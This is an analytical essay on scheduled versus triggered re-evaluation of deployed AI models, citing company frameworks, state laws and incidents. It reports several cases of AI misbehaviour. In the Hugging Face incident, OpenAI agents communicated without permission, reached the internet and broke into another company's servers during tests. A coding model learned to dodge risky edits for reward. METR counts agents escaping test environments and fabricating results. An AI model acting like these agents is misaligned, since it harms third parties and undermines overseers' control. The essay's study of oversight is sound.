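# Should deployed AI be re-evaluated on a schedule or when monitored signals trigger it?

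## What can change after a model has been released

Companies that build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before releasing them. The public then uses a model for months, sometimes longer, and in that time the test results can stop being accurate for the system in use. The usual remedy is re-evaluation, which means testing the model again after release. A developer can set the dates in advance, wait for a change or a warning sign, or do both. Which approach makes sense depends on how results go out of date and whether anyone can tell when they do.

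### What a safety evaluation establishes

In an evaluation, a tester chooses questions or tasks, gives them to the model under known conditions and scores its responses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, describes three common kinds, all of which test for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. A relative assessment compares the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think attackers lack, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon. In a threat simulation, novices work through a safe stand-in for part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare their success rates.

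A reassuring result from any of these evaluations shows only that these testers, with these tools and this much effort, could not get this version of the model to do the dangerous thing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a bottleneck assessment with today's tools but pass the same one with later tools (passing is the bad outcome here). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company policies by a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes OpenAI's safety policy as treating any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

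*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes monitoring as continuously gathering data on a model's capabilities, behaviour and use, searching the data for anomalies, and passing worrying cases to people who can act on them. Because users choose the inputs, monitoring live use can pick up things no tester thought of, but it cannot reveal a weakness that no user has run into yet.

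An audit is an outsider's check on the tests or the monitoring. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT by having a second AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas over 20 turns of conversation. Research assistants then graded every reply for behaviour such as flattery, pushback and reinforcing the delusion.

An evaluation result can go stale because the system changes, because its surroundings change, or because the tests turn out to have been weak.

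### The system changes

A deployed AI system consists of a model and the software around it. The model's weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the other parts that a provider can alter: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the filters that block harmful requests or replies, the tools and documents the model can access, the rules that route a request to one model or another, and the computing power the model may use for each answer. A host can also change how the model is served, for example by storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. Any of these changes can affect behaviour while the product's name stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept one model name, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

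Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints about the company's coding tool to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. These changes reduced code quality, and Anthropic reported no safety failure, but changing a system prompt or a reasoning setting can also affect safety.

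Changing a released model's reasoning setting can change its behaviour even if its weights stay the same. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) gave two small open models extra training on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. One of the two can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, that model's answers looked no different from those of a model given only correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Operators do turn reasoning down to save time and money, and a test of this model at its default setting would not have measured its behaviour after that change. The drift was deliberate and the models were small, so the size of the effect in a large commercial model is an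 open question.

Outsiders may find out that a model has changed only by testing it twice. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for one ChatGPT-5 model name with mid-August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and by October the ratio had reversed. The samples are small and the change was for the better, but the August figure was out of date within two months even though the model's name had stayed the same.

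### The surroundings change

A released model can become more dangerous even if nothing in it changes, because people learn to do more with it. METR points out that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove the underlying ability. Someone can therefore discover a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the refusals) months after the model passed its tests. New tools and better prompting also let an old model do more. O'Brien and colleagues expected such improvements to arrive quickly compared with the months it takes to build a new base model.

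In their invented example, a company raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour after a long period of safe use. Hobbyists have been building programs in which the model works by itself towards a goal. The higher limit lets these programs, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, keep running. Start-ups sell them to the general public, and before long someone is using them for a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company's change was minor, and most of the new risk came from methods and users that did not exist when it tested the model.

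Nobody has a good way to measure this kind of change. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR surveyed in December 2025 called for a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of improvements had built up in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The company explained that it measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them.

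### The tests turn out to be weak

Sometimes only people's knowledge of the system changes. Before Anthropic shipped a prompt line limiting the length of replies, it tested the line for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no regression. After complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and one showed a 3% drop.

Test results can also mislead when researchers test a different version of a product from the one people use. Researchers usually test chatbots through the API, the interface that programmers use, because it is easy to automate, while most people use an app or a website. Kirgis and colleagues tested both, using API models that OpenAI provides for evaluating the behaviour of its chat service. The older ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred users to outside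 help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, but the chat interface behaved worse, so an API test would have made the public product look better than it was.

A harder problem is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Kaplan notes that a model that behaves differently on test-like questions can invalidate any behavioural measurement. Kaplan looked for this in the medical-advice experiments and found no sign of it, but could not rule it out.

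Repeating a weak test gives the same false reassurance whether a schedule or a monitored signal prompted it. When the tests are weak, re-evaluation helps only if someone has improved them since the last run.

### Fixed weights, and what would end them

Once a developer deploys a frontier model, its weights normally stay the same until the next update. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Under that order, a developer knows exactly when the weights changed and can test the model again at that point.

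A model can also change after release by learning in use. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes three levels of this learning. A system can adapt within one conversation, because earlier turns affect later ones. It can store notes or memories and use them in later sessions. Or it can alter its own weights in response to experience. Chatbots already do the first two, and long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards. Changes to the weights are harder to undo, because a developer can delete a harmful document from a memory store but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

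The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose weights update with every user correction. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them are security professionals with good reasons. The assistant gradually learns that objections are usually legitimate, and it refuses less often. This change happens without an attack or a new release that would prompt another test. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, raises a similar worry about a model that slowly gains biological knowledge through use in a drug company or university laboratory.

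Monitoring would also become less reliable. Developers calibrate their monitors on the version they released, so Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the monitors to flag things the system has since learned to handle and to miss new kinds of failure. Developers can't feasibly test a system after every step of learning when each user's copy adapts separately.

According to the Oxford piece, learning of this kind had not reached frontier models at scale as of January 2026. But developers can update models much more often without it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding software, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Each version first goes through a set of automated evaluations. A bottleneck assessment can take a couple of weeks, in which time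 Cursor could ship about 67 versions at its fastest pace. Some problems appeared only in live use. Through monitoring, Cursor found that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it lost no reward for code it had not written.

### Dates, change triggers and signal triggers

Scheduled re-evaluation happens on dates fixed in advance. The clearest example in METR's survey is the South Korean company Naver, which aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold.

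A change trigger is a known alteration that calls for re-evaluation. Amazon's policy was to re-evaluate deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully raise their capabilities. OpenAI's policy also covered significant changes in how it deployed an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

A signal trigger is a monitored measurement, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answers, that prompts re-evaluation when it crosses a set limit.

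Change triggers and signal triggers both respond to events, but they have different requirements. A change trigger needs a complete change log and a rule for which entries call for re-evaluation. It will not fire for a new jailbreak, because nothing in the system has changed. A signal trigger needs a working monitor with a baseline and a limit. It can catch an unlogged change, or a shift in how people use the model, if it affects what the monitor measures.

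Anthropic knew the date of each alteration to its coding tool, so a change trigger could have fired on all three. A signal trigger would have had to rely on users' complaints, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the tool's system prompt, which is a change trigger. Outsiders are less able to use change triggers. Of nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, eight published release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them, and none let outsiders verify that the model on offer was the one in the safety report.

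A trigger need not set off the whole battery of tests. A full re-evaluation repeats the complete safety assessment: capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. A light check is a cheap, mostly automated test for use in between. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple one for comparing consecutive versions:

$$D = \frac{k}{n}$$

Here n is the number of stored requests that the developer sends to both the old and new versions, and k is the number that get a different kind of outcome from the two. Kinds of outcome include answering, declining, handing over to a human and authorising an action. With 1,000 requests and 12 differences, D is 0.012. The developer then knows which 12 requests to read. These differences aren't necessarily failures, since the new outcomes may be better. D doesn't capture changes in the content of an answer when both versions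 answer, so *RADE* pairs it with scoring for correctness.

A new version of a model can do better overall but worse on particular tasks, so an average score can hide the decline. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), on the risks to firms that build on other companies' models, calls these cases "negative flips".

Automated comparisons take days, according to the Frontier Model Forum, while threat simulations may take too many resources to run for every model. The surveyed Anthropic policy therefore used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a comprehensive one was needed. In this way, a light check with a set limit serves as the signal that triggers a fuller evaluation.

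Supporters of dates, of triggers and of mixtures part on these points:

- Whether risk grows with the time since the last evaluation. If it does not, a model tested a year ago is no likelier to go wrong this week than one tested last month, and the calendar is a poor guide.
- How much warning comes before a failure. A signal is of little use if the harm arrives before anyone can finish the re-evaluation.
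- How well monitoring can tell a real change from noise.
- What each policy costs, counting the harm from problems it misses as well as the price of the tests.
- Who decides that a re-evaluation is due, given that the company paying for it usually also keeps the change log and runs the monitor.

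## The case for fixed dates

The main argument for scheduled re-evaluation is that it can find failures nobody has noticed. Suppose an update breaks the filter that blocks questions about making biological weapons. Hardly anyone asks such questions, and someone who gets an answer has no reason to complain. Engineers call this a hidden failure because nobody notices it in normal use and only a deliberate test reveals it. A signal trigger will fire only if someone has already built a monitor for that kind of failure. A test booked for 1 March will find the broken filter without such a monitor, as long as the test covers the filter.

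A developer's knowledge of its system also gets less precise as time passes. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimates how fast this happened at one firm, using fourteen batches of evaluations of the firm's AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself). It treats the agent's true quality as something that can wander a little each week. The variance of the firm's estimate, which is the square of its typical error, is then:

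$$V(h) = P_T + qh$$

Here h is the number of weeks since the last batch, P_T is the variance just after that batch, and q is the variance added each week. In an invented example where P_T is 9 and q is 1, the typical error is 3 points just after a test, 4 points after seven weeks and 5 points after sixteen. At the real firm, about five weeks without a test or an update would have been enough to hide a change as large as the one from its biggest update. The five-week figure is rough because q is estimated from only fourteen batches.

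This calculation measures the firm's uncertainty, not danger. That uncertainty grows even if the agent stays the same, because the firm can't know that it hasn't changed. The calculation still supports setting a date, since it shows roughly when an old result stops being informative. *Reliability of AI Agents* does not work out the best interval, which would also depend on the cost of a batch and the harm from a missed problem.

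A fixed date also commits the company to re-evaluation months in advance, before anyone knows whether testing will be inconvenient. Under a trigger, someone has to judge whether a change is big enough or a signal bad enough to justify re-evaluation. That person usually works for the company that will pay for it, and so may be reluctant to order it.

Regular testing also makes results easier to compare. A company that tests only when something looks wrong has no results from ordinary periods to compare with. Kirgis and colleagues could show that ChatGPT-5's behaviour had reversed between August and October only because they had earlier results on the same prompts. Repeating a test also shows whether the company has fixed the weaknesses found in the last round.

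Finally, fixed dates help the small number of evaluators plan their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had so much material and so little capacity that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A fixed schedule would not have prevented the incident or made it smaller, but an organisation that knows its evaluation dates a year ahead can hire for them, which is hard to do for incidents.

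### Waiting to notice a jump

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes the sharpest published argument against waiting for a signal. All six authors did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. The paper grades the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, and the argument appears in its assessment of Google DeepMind, which scored 10% for evaluation frequency.

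DeepMind's policy was to assess a new frontier model at its first public release and to assess later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. It said it might test more often if the pace of progress made its "safety buffer" inadequate, but it did not define the buffer or give a timetable. Stelling and colleagues object that frequency "should not depend on noticing capability jumps", because a jump may already be too large for the safeguards by the time anyone notices it. They suggest testing at a frequent, steady pace. If better safeguards take three months to build, for example, and a company starts building them only after finding that a model has a dangerous ability, the safeguards will be at least three months late.

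DeepMind partly addresses the risk that a model will become dangerous between assessments by setting alert thresholds below the level of ability it considers dangerous. A model should then set off the alert before it reaches that level. This works if the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level is larger than any improvement a model can make between assessments. A fixed schedule relies on a similar assumption, since it limits the time between tests but not how much a model can improve in that time. The argument therefore supports frequent testing more than it supports fixed dates. In a year of fast progress, annual testing could work less well than DeepMind's rule.

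Fixed dates are less needed when an update makes a deployed model more capable, because the developer knows about the update and can test it. They are most useful for catching gains from the better prompts and tools that users find, which no change log records. Anthropic's policy measured these gains in calendar time.

Few companies have committed to a timetable. METR listed concrete timelines for evaluations as a common element of safety policies in March 2025, but seven of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 10% or less on frequency. Anthropic, the only company to set intervals based on both time and growth in computing power, scored 100%. Naver's quarterly rule scored 90%. The grades cover only written promises, so a company can score well without keeping them.

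### Anthropic's three-month interval

Anthropic has tried evaluating its models at a fixed interval. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect on 19 September 2023 and set a three-month interval between evaluations. When the company reviewed its compliance about a year later, the most recent round of evaluations had finished three days late, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026).

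The company said the delay let its teams improve their elicitation, which means using better prompts and tools to bring out a model's full ability. Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 October 2024. It clarified how to count the interval and lengthened it to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

The three-day delay was trivial, but we know about it only because there was a deadline. If the policy had been to test whenever the risk seemed to call for it, the same round of testing could not have been late. This is good evidence that a fixed date makes a lapse visible, at least to the company, but weaker evidence that outsiders would catch one, since Anthropic found and reported this lapse itself.

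It is much less clear whether six months is a better interval than three. A three-day overrun does not by itself justify three more months, so the change depends on the claim that the shorter interval made the testing worse. That may well be true. A hurried tester who fails to draw out a dangerous ability will report that the model lacks it, which could do more harm than a late result. But Anthropic did not publish a comparison of test rounds at the two intervals, and a company that finds testing burdensome would also have a motive to lengthen the interval.

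The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability. It listed these gaps separately from the missed deadline, so haste may not have caused them, but they show that a round of evaluations can be poor even when it is on time.

Anthropic concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better. The first makes the second harder, because a flexible rule is harder to check. The episode also weakens the claim that a fixed date leaves the developer no discretion. Anthropic could not decide that a particular round was unnecessary, but it could change the interval, and did. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, which now includes published Risk Reports covering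 all its deployed models.

### The dates in US state laws

A legislature can set dates that a company cannot change. Three US states have passed frontier AI laws that contain fixed dates, though none of the laws requires a developer to retest a deployed model on a schedule.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Its main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York followed with the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect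 on 1 January 2027, but its audit duty starts a year later, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The dates apply to large frontier developers. New York and Illinois define these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

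| What the date applies to | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the company's framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Sending the state summaries of any assessment of risk from the company's internal use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies |
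| Independent audit of compliance | No date | No date | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Retest of a deployed model | No date | No date | No date |

Every three months, a developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty is weaker than it looks because it sets a schedule for the summaries but not for the assessments, so a developer that has done no assessment that quarter has nothing to summarise. It also covers models the company uses internally, which may not be the ones the public uses.

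The Illinois audit does not require a retest either. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. An auditor could do all of this without testing a model. An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have required developers to publish a risk assessment report at least every 90 days, but SB 315 has no such requirement.

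For the models themselves, all three states use changes as the trigger. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. If it leaves a model unchanged for two years, none of these dates requires it to test that model again.

The laws could still make the dates that companies set for themselves enforceable, because each law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. A company that promised to test every three months and missed the deadline could be breaking the law. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In Illinois, the yearly auditor should notice the missed deadline. The company could still lengthen the interval, as Anthropic did, if it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

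This arrangement gives companies a reason to leave dates out of their frameworks, since they can't be fined for missing a deadline they never set. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can create legal exposure, but they see that exposure as the accountability frameworks are meant to provide.

### Objections to dates

A fixed date will usually fall at the wrong time. The test is largely wasted if nothing has changed, and it comes very late if something broke the day after the last one. If a problem is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, and the next test always finds it, the problem lasts for half the interval on average. That is about six and a half weeks with quarterly tests and thirteen with half-yearly ones. Some products change much faster. At its fastest pace, Cursor could ship more than 400 versions of Composer between two quarterly evaluations.

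Supporters of fixed dates can reply that a scheduled test at least limits how long a hidden failure can last. The delay before the test should be compared with how long the failure would have lasted without it. If no monitor detects the failure, that could be as long as the model stays in service, possibly years. This is a good reply for slow or hidden problems, but it helps little with a product like Composer, which needs a test for each version. Few people, however, propose relying on dates alone. *Reliability of AI Agents* assumes that a firm will routinely test after each known update, and uses scheduled tests only for changes that can't be explained from the log. Charnock and colleagues would prefer outside assessors to work inside the company continuously, and accept periodic reviews as an interim step.

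Deadlines can also lead to rushed work, as Anthropic said its three-month interval did. One remedy is to fix the day a round starts instead of the day it ends, which gives testers the time they need. Rounds could then drag on, so a company would probably also need a generous final deadline.

The opposite danger is that scheduled evaluation becomes a ritual in which staff rerun last year's tests, get the same reassuring scores and file them. Wanting to compare results over time makes this worse, because the comparison requires repeating the same tests. A developer can keep a fixed core of tests for comparison and replace the rest each round. This costs more than repeating the old set, and someone has to keep inventing new tests.

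Audits can become a formality too, especially if nobody is qualified to do them. The newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois act describes "a profession that does not exist". The act tries to prevent empty audits by requiring auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience of working with technical experts in frontier safety. They may have no financial interest in the developer, and their pay may not depend on the result. The 2028 start also leaves time for such a profession to form, but it is hard to say before the first audits whether it will.

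The last objection to fixed dates is that companies can prepare for them. A company could tighten its filters for the week of the test, or hold back a risky update until the day after. This matters little when a company tests itself, since it would know the date of its own tests anyway. It matters more with outside evaluators, but they can announce the date and keep the questions secret, compare the results with records from ordinary weeks, or add unannounced inspections. Some preparation is even welcome, because fixing a fault before the test makes the product safer, as long as the fix stays in place afterwards. A schedule doesn't protect against an update held back until after the test, so the developer also needs a rule requiring a test for such updates.

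## The case for re-evaluating when something changes

A schedule spreads testing evenly over the year, but the risk from a model can stay flat for months and then jump. Suppose a company leaves a model unchanged for ten months and then connects it to customers' email accounts. Quarterly testing would test the unchanged system three times and then leave the new connection untested for two months. A company that tests whenever it makes a significant change would run one round, and could finish it before any customer used the connection.

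The time saved matters because few people can do this work. While they repeat a test that has already given reassuring results, they can't evaluate a new model or replace a test that has turned out to be weak.

A trigger also gives testers somewhere to start. If they know the email connection is new, they can check whether a malicious message could take control of the model. A targeted test like this is quicker than a full re-evaluation, though it can miss side effects, as Anthropic's first tests of its limit on reply length did.

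### What the risk modellers preferred

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. A risk model is a structured estimate of how likely an AI system is to contribute to some harm, and how bad the harm would be. For cyberattacks, it might combine the number of attackers, how often they try and their chance of succeeding with an AI's help at each step. The workshop supports triggers for re-evaluation only by analogy, because updating a risk model is different from retesting the AI. But in both cases, facts gathered on one date become less accurate later.

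The participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model. They did generally agree that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt updates, "rather than by fixed calendar schedules alone". The word "alone" leaves room for dates as well. The workshop paper gives four examples of triggers:

- the release of a significantly more capable model
- the documentation of a new kind of attack campaign
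- the results of a new capability evaluation
- the discovery that a core assumption of the risk model is wrong.

According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues, updating only on a fixed schedule leads to too few updates when things change quickly and wasted effort when they don't.

A capability evaluation is an odd trigger for retesting a deployed model, because someone must already have had another reason to run it. A trigger based on the assumptions behind a risk model is more useful. Participants suggested recording every assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are in it. The modellers could then check the list against new information, such as threat reports, incident databases and usage logs.

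A developer could do the same for a deployed model. It might have judged the model safe partly because novices failed at one laboratory step even with the model's help. If a later study found novices succeeding at that step, the developer would know which conclusion was no longer supported and which test to repeat. Without a written list, this depends on someone remembering why the developer thought the model was safe.

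### Microsoft's objection to six-monthly reports

Some companies have made a similar argument against regular reporting. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules that helps AI developers comply with the EU AI Act. Its second draft would have required developers of the riskiest models to report every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission to the German government, objected that these reports "are not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers into writing "redundant documentation". It asked instead for updates after "major shifts in a model's risk profile".

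Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the submission to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025, according to *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), an entry in Germany's public lobbying register, the Lobbyregister. The German industry federation BDI also complained of costly reporting in the draft Code in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

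Microsoft's objection is a reasonable argument against repetitive paperwork, since a second report on an unchanged model may only repeat the first, but it gives little support for testing models less often. The draft asked for reports on whether companies were following their own rules, and a company can stop following them even if its models stay the same. Anthropic found its three-day overrun by reviewing its compliance, and no shift in a model's risk would have prompted that review. Microsoft also had an interest in the outcome, since it builds AI models and could have had to write the reports.

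### How companies word their triggers

How well a trigger works depends on its wording, and the latest policies leave much to the company's judgement. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, narrowed the company's rule for reassessing later versions of a model. A version must still have "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" to need another assessment. DeepMind must also "believe such material capability increase could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

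Under the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the first condition, material improvement, was enough to trigger a reassessment. DeepMind can now decide not to reassess a version even if it finds that the version is materially better. This is sensible if the model has only improved at something like translating poetry. But the decision now also depends on what the company believes, which outsiders can't measure the way they can measure a gain in performance.

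To apply the first condition, DeepMind looks at a version's scores on general benchmarks and at features such as its size. It may also run light checks to help with the second. It compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the version just before, so small gains don't add up unnoticed. Ten updates that each raise a score by 2% raise it by about 22% in total.

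The two conditions apply to new versions of a model. If users find new ways to misuse an unchanged model, DeepMind relies on further analysis, including monitoring after release, done "as appropriate".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers more kinds of change. It was published on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess a model's risks, and update the safety report as appropriate, if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the basis for accepting those risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

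OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model, but this wording does not commit it to doing so.

Alongside these triggers, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exception makes the scheduled update depend on a change in the model. A new jailbreak doesn't change the model's capabilities, so it would not require an update at the six-month point, though it could still count as undermining the basis for accepting the risk.

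| Trigger | Company | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a new frontier model | Google DeepMind | The release, if it is public |
| "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" | Google DeepMind | Test scores, if both versions are available, but not where the company draws the line |
| Belief that the increase could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Google DeepMind | Nothing, unless the company publishes its reasoning |
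| "the release of an updated model" (optional light check) | OpenAI | The release, if the company announces it |
| Uses or integrations that "materially increase risk" | OpenAI | Whether a new integration exists, but not how the company judged its risk |
| "a serious incident" | OpenAI | The incident, if someone makes it public |

None of these triggers is based on a set amount of extra training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Anthropic once used growth in computing power to help set its testing intervals. A number leaves less room for argument than "meaningful" or "material", but outsiders rarely know how much compute a company has used. An auditor with access to the company's records could check whether it had reached the threshold, while the public would still have to trust the company.

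OpenAI's other policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier model release, a promise outsiders can easily check. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting this policy in August 2026.

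An outside commentary on DeepMind's update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, complains that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Much the same is true of OpenAI's triggers. Some judgement is unavoidable, since nobody can list in advance every change that might matter. A company can still make its judgement easier to check by writing down beforehand what would change its mind. OpenAI says it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. If it published those conditions for each model, outsiders could see when one occurred.

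### When the trigger is the harm itself

The main objection to triggers is that some of them fire only after harm has occurred. Re-evaluating a model after a serious incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon, does not help the victims of that incident.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal cybersecurity tests. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When the agents got stuck on difficult test tasks, they looked for solutions on other companies' systems. Because the public was not using these models, the incident is not evidence of how deployed models deteriorate, but it does illustrate how late a response can come.

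OpenAI and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) together give this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents without permission, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided that the test did not need to stop.
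- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. It made repairs and then resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **11 and 12 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests. The next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face.
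- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its involvement.

Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories by the time OpenAI began stopping the tests. METR published the findings of its outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in.

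The investigation also covered a short period. Redwood Research, which took part, lists its scope as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the first sighting in late May. A review triggered by an incident tends to concentrate on the incident and may give less attention to the earlier decisions that allowed it.

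### Near misses and earlier signals

Supporters of triggers can reply that the company set its trigger too late. OpenAI had one warning about six weeks before the break-in and a second two weeks before it. Axios reports that the company has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If the rule had been to stop the test and start a review after any unauthorised internet access, the review would have started in May.

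This reply is persuasive about the rule, but people also have to know when to apply it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know that the agents had been exchanging messages, or what this meant. The company had received the warning, but it had not got to the people who could have acted on it. Important signals are also much easier to pick out after the event. On 27 June, the on-call staff were looking at an alert about a test in which they expected the models to attack software.

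Some signals appeared during training. OpenAI later reviewed its records using monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that unauthorised communication and probing of the surrounding systems had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Either trend could have prompted a closer look before the model took a hacking test. However, OpenAI had improved these monitors using what it learned from the incident, so its earlier monitors might have missed the trends.

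Near misses can also trigger re-evaluation. METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents from large companies defying what users wanted, escaping their test environments or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. A minor incident could then prompt a re-evaluation before a major one occurs.

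An incident at one company can also be an early warning for others. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Other developers could check their test environments before having such an incident themselves, but only because the companies had disclosed what happened.

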